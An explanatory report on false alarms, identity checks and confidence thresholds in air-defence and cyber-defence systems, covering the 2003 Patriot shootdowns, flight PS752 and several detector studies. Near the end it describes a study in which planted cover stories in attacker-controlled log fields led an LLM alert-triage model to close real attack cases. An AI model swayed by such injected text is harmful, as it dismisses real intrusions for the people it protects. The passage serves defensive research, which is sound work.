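On the range, the researchers scored each defender by adding the damage from the attack to the disruption from the defence, so lower scores were better. One version of the attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server. Against it, with users present, a defender that did nothing scored 2,883 points, the best of the trained agents scored 5,812, and the defender that responded to every alert scored 9,525, so automatic response was worse than no response. Against an attacker that explored more widely, doing nothing scored 10,875 points and the best agent scored 8,597, so automation helped.

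Five people experienced in reading logs averaged about 2,900 points against each attacker. Against the attacker heading for the payroll server, they allowed more damage than the defender that responded to every alert, but caused a tenth of the disruption. The sample is small, and the scores depend on how heavily the exercise weighted keeping machines available. Still, the people were much better at ignoring false alerts.

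Nyberg and colleagues also describe what went wrong while they ran the experiments:

- The first version of the command to isolate a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there.
- Some commands never ran, for instance because a queue was full, but the defender assumed that they had worked.
- The attack program malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.
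- Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down.
- The machine from which the attack started had no monitoring software, by mistake, for the whole evaluation.

The researchers fixed the first fault by leaving the monitoring connection open. After the malfunction, they began each day with an unopposed attack to check that the attacker worked. They would probably have found none of these problems by counting only false alerts.

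### Rates with different denominators

Two detectors with the same false positive rate of about 1% can differ greatly in how often they disturb a crew. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, tested a detector that checks each second of sound for propeller noise. They set its threshold so that 1% of drone-free seconds in their own recordings would trigger it, which is about 36 false detections an hour. The rate stayed at about 1% on recordings of road traffic but rose to 2.5% on a broader collection of everyday sounds. In that collection, the detector wrongly detected a drone in 16.8% of washing-machine segments, 16.2% of chainsaw segments and 14.3% of insect segments.

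*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that detects birds of prey so that a wind turbine can shut down before they reach it. The system mistook 1.1% of non-bird objects for birds. If it classified each object once and 100 non-bird objects passed in an hour, it would raise about one false alarm, compared with 36 for the microphone. Paragliders from a nearby airfield significantly raised the false positive rate, which would not have happened at a site without an airfield.

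Some results depend on the base rate, the share of real targets in the test data. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports that a radar classifier detected 87% of small drones, with a precision of 81% and an accuracy of 86%. If the classifier sorts objects into only two classes, these figures imply that drones made up about 42% of the test set and that it mistook about 15% of the other objects for drones. With the same error rates in a city where one object in 1,000 is a drone, its precision would be about 0.6%. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of camera detectors in different seasons and weather, also counts false alarms as a share of all detections, so its results would change with the base rate.

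An evaluator can also measure the false alarm rate per encounter. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests ways to spot uncrewed vessels disguised as ordinary boats. It sets thresholds so that about 5% of recorded harmless encounters raise a flag. The system checks a vessel every minute for up to an hour and flags it the first time a check exceeds the threshold. An encounter can therefore include dozens of checks that could each raise a false alarm, but it counts as one false alarm at most.

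The table lists these rates with the extra information a designer would need to turn each into false alarms per day.

| Detector | Reported figure | Counted per | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone listening for drones | 1% | second of drone-free sound | How the system combines seconds into alarms |
| Camera looking for birds | 1.1% | non-bird object | Non-bird objects per day |
| Radio detector | 50% | scan with only a controller on | Scans per day with only a controller on |
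| Urban drone radar | 19% of alarms false | alarm | Number of objects and the share that are drones |
| Check for disguised vessels | 5% (target) | harmless encounter | Encounters per day |
| Alerts on the network range | 3.3% | attack step in each time step | Number of attack steps monitored |

Some trials do not measure important kinds of false alarm. *EventRadar* (2026), a field study of a camera system for detecting drones 700 metres to 1.5 kilometres away, counts false positives only in time windows that contain a drone, although a detector in service would spend most of its time watching a sky without one. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class so that they could test models trained on civilian pictures. Their results therefore cannot show how often a model would mistake a car for a tank.

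A European project has tried to standardise trials of counter-drone systems. Its leader, Geert De Cubber, told Janes (2023) that companies' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones were "worthless" without a standard test. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes the project's method, which was tried out in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The method measures false positives by how long false tracks last, so one ten-minute track counts the same as ten one-minute tracks, although the ten might interrupt an operator ten times. GPS loggers on the test drones provide the record of what was in the air, so a detector that correctly reported a drone from outside the trial would apparently be marked as giving a false positive. The project treats the performance results as security-sensitive and does not release them, so outside buyers cannot use them to compare products.

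### A test plan

The designer should first record what passes the deployment site, including at night and in bad weather, then test the system on a sample of those harmless objects and count the errors for each type separately. Testing 300 balloons without an error would show that the system misjudges fewer than about 1% of balloons, while testing only 20 would leave a possible rate of 14%. To get the site's overall rate, the designer multiplies each type's error rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results. For the acoustic detector, chainsaws running 5% of the time would raise the total from 36 false verdicts an hour to about 63. The test cannot show how the system will treat something that never appeared during the survey.

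The complete system should then run at the site with its automatic response disabled. It records every response it would have made, and people investigate what each object was. This tests the system on real traffic without endangering anyone, but it can take a long time. An airport with 500 flights a day would need 246 days to reach 123,000 flights, assuming that repeated flights by the same aircraft on the same routes count as independent trials. A remote outpost with five flights a day would need 67 years, so it would have to rely partly on data from other sites and keep monitoring errors after deployment.

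A trial in which the system runs without acting reveals false alarms better than missed attacks, because nobody may notice an attack that the system overlooked. Staged attacks can partly make up for this. Because a real intruder may be present on a live network, investigators there cannot assume that every alert is false, as the researchers could on their range. The trial also does not show what the system's responses would have caused, such as isolation blocking a machine's alerts or employees switching machines back on. A designer needs a range to test those effects safely.

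Finally, evaluators should introduce faults deliberately, such as by switching off a transponder, loading the wrong codes, disconnecting a sensor or filling the command queue, and count the errors under each fault. Suppose a system misjudges 1 in 100,000 friendly aircraft with working transponders but 1 in 50 with dead ones, and 1 friendly aircraft in 500 has a dead transponder. The overall error rate is then about 1 in 20,000, and dead transponders cause four-fifths of the errors. Evaluators would need about 60,000 error-free flights in ordinary traffic to show that the overall rate is below 1 in 20,000, but only 150 error-free runs with dead transponders to show that the rate under that fault is below 1 in 50.

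These runs show how the system behaves when a fault occurs, but the designer still needs maintenance records from the field to know how often faults occur. Faults may also occur together, for example when battle damage disables a radio and a sensor at once. Evaluators can add tired crews, conflicting reports and several simultaneous tracks to find out where people start making mistakes, but they cannot reproduce the fear of a crew that believes a missile is about to hit it.

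## Setting the criteria for "hostile" and cross-checking identity

An air defence computer can measure only how closely a track matches what the system's designers expect of an attacker. A friendly aircraft that flies like an attacker therefore gets labelled hostile, unless the crew has other information about its identity.

### How a track becomes "hostile"

The simplest criteria are a set of ranges. For example, a rule for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, might require a track to fly faster than 200 metres a second, descend, head within 15 degrees of the radar and give no IFF reply. A fighter landing at an airfield behind the radar can meet the first three conditions on every flight, and it also meets the fourth if its transponder fails.

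Raising the minimum speed to 500 metres a second would exclude every aircraft flying below the speed of sound, but also any slower missile. Designers who don't know which missiles the enemy owns have a reason to cover every missile it might have. Each missile they add can widen the ranges that count as hostile, and wider ranges include more friendly aircraft.

A learned classifier estimates from examples how strongly each feature indicates a threat. It can be wrong if it treats related features as independent evidence. Suppose missiles are always fast, descending and heading for the radar, and each of these features also appears in one friendly aircraft in ten. Each feature then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and multiplying the three gives 1,000. But an aircraft coming in to land has all three features at once. If one friendly aircraft in 20 is landing, the true combined ratio is only 20.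 A more complex classifier can learn that these features occur together if its training examples include enough landings.

The weight of a missing IFF reply also varies, though the screen may look the same in each case. If one friendly aircraft in 500 has a dead transponder and missiles never reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 500. If one harmless aircraft in ten is an airliner without a military transponder, the ratio drops to about 10. If the battery has not loaded the right codes, no aircraft can answer, so the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence either way.

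A system's criteria can also come from an earlier system built for a different job. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is far more traffic that it could mistake for a threat. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

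### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The account below comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the air force's inquiry.

A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, it fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the second Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend, and killed both men aboard.

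The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. They already included a missing IFF reply, so the crew learned little when their own IFF query went unanswered.

In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, asked how the software could confuse a Tornado with an anti-radiation missile. He said the only such missile in the theatre was HARM, an American weapon that flies at about twice the speed of sound, whereas the Tornado could have been flying at no more than about 0.8 times the speed of sound. The broad criteria may explain the confusion, since a speed range wide enough for every anti-radiation missile in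 the world might include a Tornado. If Postol was right about HARM, there were almost no hostile anti-radiation missiles to detect, and almost every alarm of this type would have been false.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, had passed a check before engine start. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew had to know about the fault to use it. Postol was not convinced that the transponder had failed. He argued that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so it could not confirm that the battery's crew had sent a proper query. The lack of replies during the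 rest of the flight makes a fault on the aircraft the better explanation, though not a certain one.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew that could see the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and its poor communications may have made them harder to obtain. But the codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have stopped the Mode 1 reply too.

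Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not teach them to recognise false alarms. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the Tornado's crew followed those procedures correctly. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew that their transponder was not working.

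### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. The Register quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the Americans, who at first thought Iraqi mortars were attacking. Riggs also described screens that showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. A crew that believes such a label may point its radar at a friendly aircraft, whose pilot then has reason to treat the battery as hostile.

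On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Hawley describes how a precaution adopted after the Tornado shootdown contributed. Commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the computer stayed in automatic mode. The computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

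Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but the computers were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It launched a PAC-3 interceptor, whose own seeker switches on near the target. The seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

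According to the Defense Science Board's summary of the incident, Patriot classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the computer classified interference as a missile, and the aircraft happened to be nearby. The difference affects which safeguard would have worked. An IFF query to a false track gets no reply, even if nearby aircraft have working transponders. If Hawley is right, a second radar that detected nothing at that position would have been much more useful.

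### Where the British and American inquiries differ

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the 2003 incidents. First, Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft could not reliably share tracks or tell when two of them were tracking the same object. Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to a campaign with few enemy missiles.

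The British inquiry investigated a single loss and found faults specific to it. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, reported the findings to Parliament and singled out the Tornado's failed IFF, the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement as contributory factors. The Board's public summary does not discuss the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. It recommends repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control.

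The two inquiries also explain the battery's isolation differently. In the British account, the battery was cut off because its equipment had not arrived. The Board thought that any Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because even its closest link, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak. The Board's explanation is more worrying for a designer, because delivering the missing equipment would have helped only one battery and left the other 60 or so with a poor view of the airspace.

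According to Hawley, a US Army board on the F/A-18 case recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq housing American troops. It expected the United States to strike back and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but left the city's airspace open. One of these launchers, a Russian-made Tor, shot down a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Imam Khomeini International Airport. The times below come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which takes several of them from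 Iran's final report.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:00 | Iran fires missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| About 04:00 | The military takes over approval of airline departures |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 metres, according to Iran |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects it |
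| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report the target to a coordination centre, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes, killing all 176 people aboard |

The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) attributes the mistake to four successive errors. The crew failed to realign the launcher with north after moving it, the operator's message did not get through, the operator classified the aircraft as a threat, and the operator fired without an order. Under Iranian procedures, an operator who could not reach the coordination centre was not allowed to fire. The investigators considered that preventing any one of these errors would have saved the aircraft.

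The investigators put the alignment error at 107 degrees, which Iran's final report changed to 105. The airliner was southeast of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest on a course of 309. Adding 107 to the bearing and the course gives a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly west-southwest, and a course of 56. The investigators' text gives the false course as 52 degrees, but Janes (2020) noticed that their map gives 56.

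The error rotated the whole picture around the launcher but did not change any object's distance, height or speed. The airliner was in fact flying towards the launcher, within about 14 degrees of a direct course, but on the screen it appeared to come from the direction of Iraq instead of from the airport. The Government of Canada's experts suggested that an operator assigned to watch the sector towards Iraq might have fixated on a target there and overlooked signs that it was an airliner taking off.

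An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. But according to Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, the last 20 after the failed message.

### What remains disputed about flight 752

The Canadian and Iranian governments agree that an Iranian launcher fired two missiles at an airliner that was on a normal course with a working transponder. Video of the launches supports this, although Iran denied it for three days. Canada found no evidence that anyone planned the attack, and nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator mistook the aircraft for a threat and fired without permission. Iran controls the witnesses and the launcher's recorders, so the lack of contrary evidence only modestly supports its account.

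The alignment error is likely but unproven. The Canadian investigators judged it consistent with the launcher's design. Extracts from Iran's final report in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) describe a re-enactment in which a Boeing 737 twice flew a similar route past two launchers at the original site, one correctly aligned and one misaligned. Operators of the aligned launcher saw it come from the airport, while those at the misaligned one saw it approach from the west. The test confirms that misalignment could make the aircraft appear to come from the wrong direction, but it cannot show that the original launcher was misaligned, or that a crew who did not know about the test would have called the aircraft hostile.

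Iran says that the error arose during the 100-metre move and that the launcher then stayed on standby until 06:07. On that account, flight 752 was the first departure its operator saw, leaving little time to notice the fault. FlightGlobal noted that the investigators do not appear to have explored how the airliner's delayed departure affected events. The Government of Canada doubted Iran's explanation, because such launchers do not normally need realigning after so short a move and a unit on high alert was unlikely to have been inactive for over an hour. Four other airliners left between the move and flight 752's take-off. If the launcher was operating, each would have appeared in the wrong place, and the launcher's commanders missed several chances to correct the fault.

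Canada's investigators also could not confirm that the operator ever sent the message. If communications did fail, they thought an overloaded network was a more likely cause than jamming, for which they found no evidence.

The governments disagree most about responsibility. Iran's final report focused on the operator's errors, whereas Canada also blamed the commanders and the officials who had kept the airspace open. Ukraine called the Iranian report "a cynical attempt to hide (the) true causes", according to SpaceWar. Yet even in the extracts in AeroInside, the investigators admit that the risk assessment did not match real conditions, partly because it ignored the errors people make during rapid changes in alert level. When the investigators asked the original assessors to repeat their work with the new information, the assessors again judged the flight safe.

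### Five ways to check identity

A context check tests the classifier's verdict against information from other sources. Each check below can prevent a mistaken engagement, but an attacker can exploit most of them.

A valid encrypted IFF reply can rule out an enemy. Besides the failures already described, the interrogator and the aircraft may use incompatible equipment. The Government of Canada's experts noted that some Russian military interrogators transmit in a different radio band from the one airliners use. They could not establish whether the Tehran launcher had such an interrogator, or any working IFF.

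Tracks shared by other radars can show where an object came from. If another radar detected the object taking off from a runway two minutes ago, it is not a missile from a neighbouring country. This check fails when the link is down or when a computer matches the wrong tracks. A battery's own mistaken track may also come back from headquarters and look like independent confirmation.

A flight plan can explain why an airliner is at a particular place and time. Iran's military had flight 752's plan and had approved its departure, but there is no public evidence that either fact reached the missile launcher's crew. A printed timetable would have been a poor substitute because the flight left late, after staff unloaded baggage to reduce its weight. An attacker may also copy a published route and schedule.

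Safe corridors are routes on which a battery holds its fire as long as an aircraft keeps to an agreed height and speed. The Defense Science Board recommended them for aircraft returning to base. The corridors require no reply from the aircraft, so they can protect one with a transponder that has failed. However, a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow the route, and an enemy who discovers the route can fly along it. According to the Canadian experts, some crews with older launchers draw civilian air lanes on their radar displays by hand and confirm them with their commanders.

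A second type of sensor can show that a track is false or reveal what kind of object it is. The Tor can carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although the experts warned that light near the horizon can interfere with it. Flight 752, like other airliners, was also broadcasting its position by radio. A simple receiver beside the launcher could have picked up that broadcast without any link to headquarters. The operator would then have seen a broadcast position in the southeast with no matching radar track, and a radar track in the west-southwest with no matching broadcast, both at the same distance. This would have strongly suggested that the radar was misaligned. Because the broadcasts are unencrypted, an enemy can fake them, so a crew should not treat one as proof that an aircraft is friendly.

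### When two checks fail together

Suppose that over several years 10,000 friendly aircraft fly in a way that meets a battery's hostile criteria. The battery checks them against shared tracks and against flight plans, and each check fails to recognise 2% of them, or 200 aircraft. If the failures are independent, both checks miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the aircraft, which is four of the 10,000.

Now suppose that both checks use the same datalink, which is down 1% of the time and causes half of each check's failures. Let c be the share of time the link is down, and r the rate at which each check fails for other reasons while it is up, here about 1%. Then

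P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × r²

which comes to about 0.0101. The two checks together now miss 101 aircraft instead of four, although each is exactly as reliable as before.

| Checks in use | Friendly aircraft missed by every check, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 200 |
| Two independent checks | 4 |
| Two checks on one datalink | 101 |
| Three checks on one datalink | 100 |
| Two checks on one datalink, plus an independent check that misses 10% | 10 |

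Adding a camera that does not need the link saves 91 aircraft, even though it fails five times as often, while adding a third check on the same link saves one. The average also doesn't show that the danger is concentrated in the periods when the link is down. A link that is down 1% of the time is down for about seven hours a month, and during those hours neither check protects anyone. The battery should therefore record a check it could not run as "unavailable", never as "no sign of a friend".

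A wrong alignment can defeat a different group of checks, those that compare an aircraft's position with flight plans, air lanes and shared tracks. With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft 12 kilometres away appears about 19 kilometres from its true position, so it matches none of them. Much smaller errors can matter at longer range. If a safe corridor 10 kilometres wide runs towards the launcher, an error of six degrees makes an aircraft 50 kilometres away on the centre line appear outside the corridor.

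A designer can look for such weaknesses by listing the likely faults and marking which checks would survive each one. For a launcher like the one near Tehran, the list might start like this:

| Check | Datalink down | Launcher misaligned | Transponder without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF query | Works if the codes are loaded | Works if the interrogator turns with the radar | Fails |
| Shared tracks | Fails | Fails, but the mismatch can reveal the error | Works |
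| Flight plans | Fails without a current local copy | Fails | Works |
| Safe corridors | Works with a stored map | Fails | Works |
| Camera on the launcher | Works | Works | Works if it can see the aircraft |

Every column needs at least one check that works, and preferably two. A crew can also test for misalignment with little effort by comparing any airliner's radar position with its known position from air traffic control, and repeating this after each move.

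Extra checks also increase the risk of missing an attack. If a battery holds fire whenever any one of three checks indicates a friend, and each check independently clears 2% of attackers by mistake, the battery will hold fire on about 6% of attackers. The designer can reduce this risk by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, so that an encrypted reply is enough to stop an engagement but an unencrypted broadcast only prompts a closer look.

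The same faults occur on office networks. When security software sees a login from an unfamiliar country, it might check the employee's travel bookings, check whether the laptop is known, and ask the employee to confirm the login by phone. If all three checks go through one identity server, an outage there makes every traveller look like an intruder. An error in the database that assigns internet addresses to countries resembles a misaligned launcher, because it makes honest employees appear to be somewhere unexpected. Phone confirmation through a separate service would still work during either fault.

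## Requiring a minimum confidence before responding

When a link is down or no flight plan exists, the system may have no context to check a detection against and has to rely on its classifier's confidence score. If the score is below a set threshold, the system abstains, either by withholding its response or by asking a person. This helps only if high-scoring classifications tend to be correct, and in unfamiliar conditions they often aren't.

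### Acting, asking or holding back

The harm-minimising rule weighs the harm of a mistaken response, F, against the harm that a correct one prevents, M, but it leaves out the option of asking a person. Asking has its own harm, A, which includes the reviewer's time and whatever an attacker does in the meantime. If the reviewer always decides correctly, which is generous, asking is the best choice when A is smaller than both (1 − p) × F and p × M, where p is again the probability of a real threat. That gives a range:

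A / M < p < 1 − A / F

Suppose that isolating a server by mistake costs $10,000, a correct isolation prevents $100,000 of damage, and a review costs $200. The software should ignore alerts with less than a 0.2% chance of being real, isolate the server above 98%, and request a review for anything in between. If slower reviews raise the cost to $2,000 each, the review range shrinks to between 2% and 80%. The range disappears when a review costs about $9,100, leaving the single threshold of 9% from the original rule.

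The right threshold therefore depends on how fast people can answer. When a missile is 15 seconds from a ship, asking a person may do as much harm as holding fire, which would leave no confidence level at which asking is the best choice. *DRMD* (2025) trains a malware detector to learn a similar trade-off by letting it abstain, and tests three different penalties for each abstention.

### Checking whether scores match results

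A score can serve as the probability in this rule only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores closely match the observed share of correct verdicts. To measure calibration, an evaluator groups past "hostile" verdicts by score and counts how many objects in each group were hostile. The table shows invented results for two classifiers.

| Score | Verdicts checked | Correct, calibrated classifier | Correct, overconfident classifier |
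|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 63 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 74 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 91 |

For the earlier choice between an airliner and a missile, the rule required a 90% chance that the object was a missile. The calibrated classifier reaches that level at a score of 0.90. The overconfident one seems to reach it only at 0.99, and even that is uncertain, because 91 correct verdicts out of 100 are compatible with a true share of correct verdicts between about 84% and 95%. If the true share is 91%, an evaluator would need to check roughly 3,000 verdicts at that score to be confident that it exceeds 90%.

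The evaluator also has to check verdicts close to the threshold, rather than the average of everything above it. Suppose the rule requires 80% and the designer sets the overconfident classifier's threshold at 0.90. Only 74% of the verdicts at 0.90 are correct, so responding to those does more harm than holding back. Yet 165 of the 200 verdicts at or above 0.90 are correct, or 82.5%, because the verdicts at 0.99 are more accurate and raise the average.

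### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Even a well-calibrated classifier becomes overconfident when it is used where attacks are rarer than in its test data. Suppose half the alerts in the test data were attacks, but only one in 100 is an attack in the office that uses the classifier. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 in the test data. Elkan's correction for the different attack rate lowers those odds to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

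The same calculation in reverse gives the score that a site needs for a real probability of 90%.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Real probability at a score of 0.95 | Score needed for a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.988 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.9989 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.9999 |

Where attacks are rare, the threshold has to be very close to 1, and few developers have enough data to check whether scores that high are calibrated. At a score of 0.9989, about one verdict in 900 should be wrong on the original test data. An evaluator would need about 2,700 verdicts at that score with no errors to show that the error rate is no higher.

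### Containment at 0.8 and at 0.95

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested confidence thresholds in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The simulation produced about 420,000 log events a day. It included both attacks and harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. Earlier stages combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then labelled each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence level for each label.

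In one two-day run with 73 attack cases, Canale compared three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software isolated the machine or account at once if the model called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a person. The third policy raised the threshold for isolation to 0.95.

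| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 | Automatic at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 | Not given |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not given |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not given |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16 | 14 |
| Automatic actions on harmless activity, a day | None | 2 | 1.3 |

Automation at a minimum confidence of 0.8 contained attacks about 20 minutes sooner and removed more than 90% of the reviews, but it contained 15 fewer cases. Much of that loss probably came from the model closing alerts about real attacks, which is a separate decision from isolating machines. A designer could automate only the isolation and send every other alert to a person. That would leave roughly 60 reviews a day instead of 6, but the model could no longer dismiss an attack without human review.

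Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 made little difference. Canale scored a day and a half of activity, so the daily rates correspond to 24 actions with three mistakes at 0.8, and 21 actions with two mistakes at 0.95. The higher threshold therefore prevented one mistaken isolation and two correct ones. The lower threshold was better if a mistake does as much harm as a correct isolation prevents, but the higher one was better if a mistake does three times as much. The results differ by only three actions, so the run is too small to show which threshold is better.

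The simulation also had far more attacks than a real company would, at about 49 cases a day for 200 people. At a threshold of 0.8, 14 of the 16 daily isolations (88%) were correct. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, there would be about one correct isolation a week and still two mistaken ones a day. Only about 7% of isolations would then be correct, or 9% with the stricter threshold.

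Other features of the simulation favour automation. Every system kept complete logs, and the software could look up who owned each device. Canale therefore treats the good results as best cases. The human reviewers were also simulated, with delays based on a model of working hours, and Canale gives no count of their mistakes. A more elaborate version of the system found 88% of cases of familiar attack types, but 17% of cases of types that nobody had considered when tuning the detection rules.

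### Stated confidence

The language models' stated confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Smaller models that Canale trained for the task reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every example in their training data had that value. Any minimum confidence would therefore accept either all of their verdicts or none.

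Attackers can also influence the score. Canale let a program write text into fields that an intruder controls, such as the name of a file or the reason given for emergency access. The program received only the model's verdict and could try again. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a debugging session "authorized by the SRE team", the engineers who keep the service running. Within eight attempts, the program got the smaller commercial model to close 56% of the attack cases that the model had previously kept open. The rate fell to 30% when Canale allowed the model to close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score from the earlier stages was below 0.9.

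Canale concluded that fixed rules should limit the model's authority before it answers. In the recommended design, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe signals. Over three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. The model lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three later runs.

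### High scores on unfamiliar files

A very high confidence threshold does not protect against a classifier that makes mistakes with high confidence. Canale trained a neural network to detect malware from the raw bytes of real Windows programs. In ordinary tests, it detected 99.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then tested it on 3,634 harmless programs built with a toolchain (the software that turns source code into a finished program) that was missing from its training data. The network gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. If that score alone could trigger isolation, even a threshold of 0.999 would have allowed about 650 mistaken responses.

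The network had partly learned to recognise toolchains instead of malware. A second classifier, which used structural features of the files, still detected 99.2% of malware in the same test. Requiring both to agree would probably have prevented many of the mistakes, because the second classifier did not depend on the same shortcut.

Slower changes can also undermine a threshold. Canale trained another malware classifier on three months of files and set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the classifier remained excellent at ranking malicious files above harmless ones, but its false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. A team that monitored only the ranking would have missed a sixfold increase in false alarms. Monthly retraining cut the 0.62% rate to 0.03% but only reduced the 0.35% rate to 0.34%.

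### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

Some systems abstain for reasons other than a low score, such as when a new object differs too much from the training examples. This could flag an aircraft type missing from the training data. On a busy network, however, new things appear all the time. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulation, the system gave less weight to novelty, and its detection of attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

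Another approach is to train several models separately and abstain when they are collectively unsure or disagree. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, trained a malware detector on ordinary files and tested it on a collection made up mainly of packed malware, which hides its contents by compressing or encrypting them. A rejection method based on one model's probabilities had an incorrect acceptance rate, the rate at which wrong verdicts got through, of 22.8%. Using the uncertainty of a group of neural networks instead reduced it to 16%, which is still too high for an irreversible response.

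The group of networks also did better than a single network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Yumlembam and colleagues suspect that the single network relied too heavily on the examples of unfamiliar files it was trained on. A military developer would face the same difficulty, because nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar aircraft or weapon the system might encounter.

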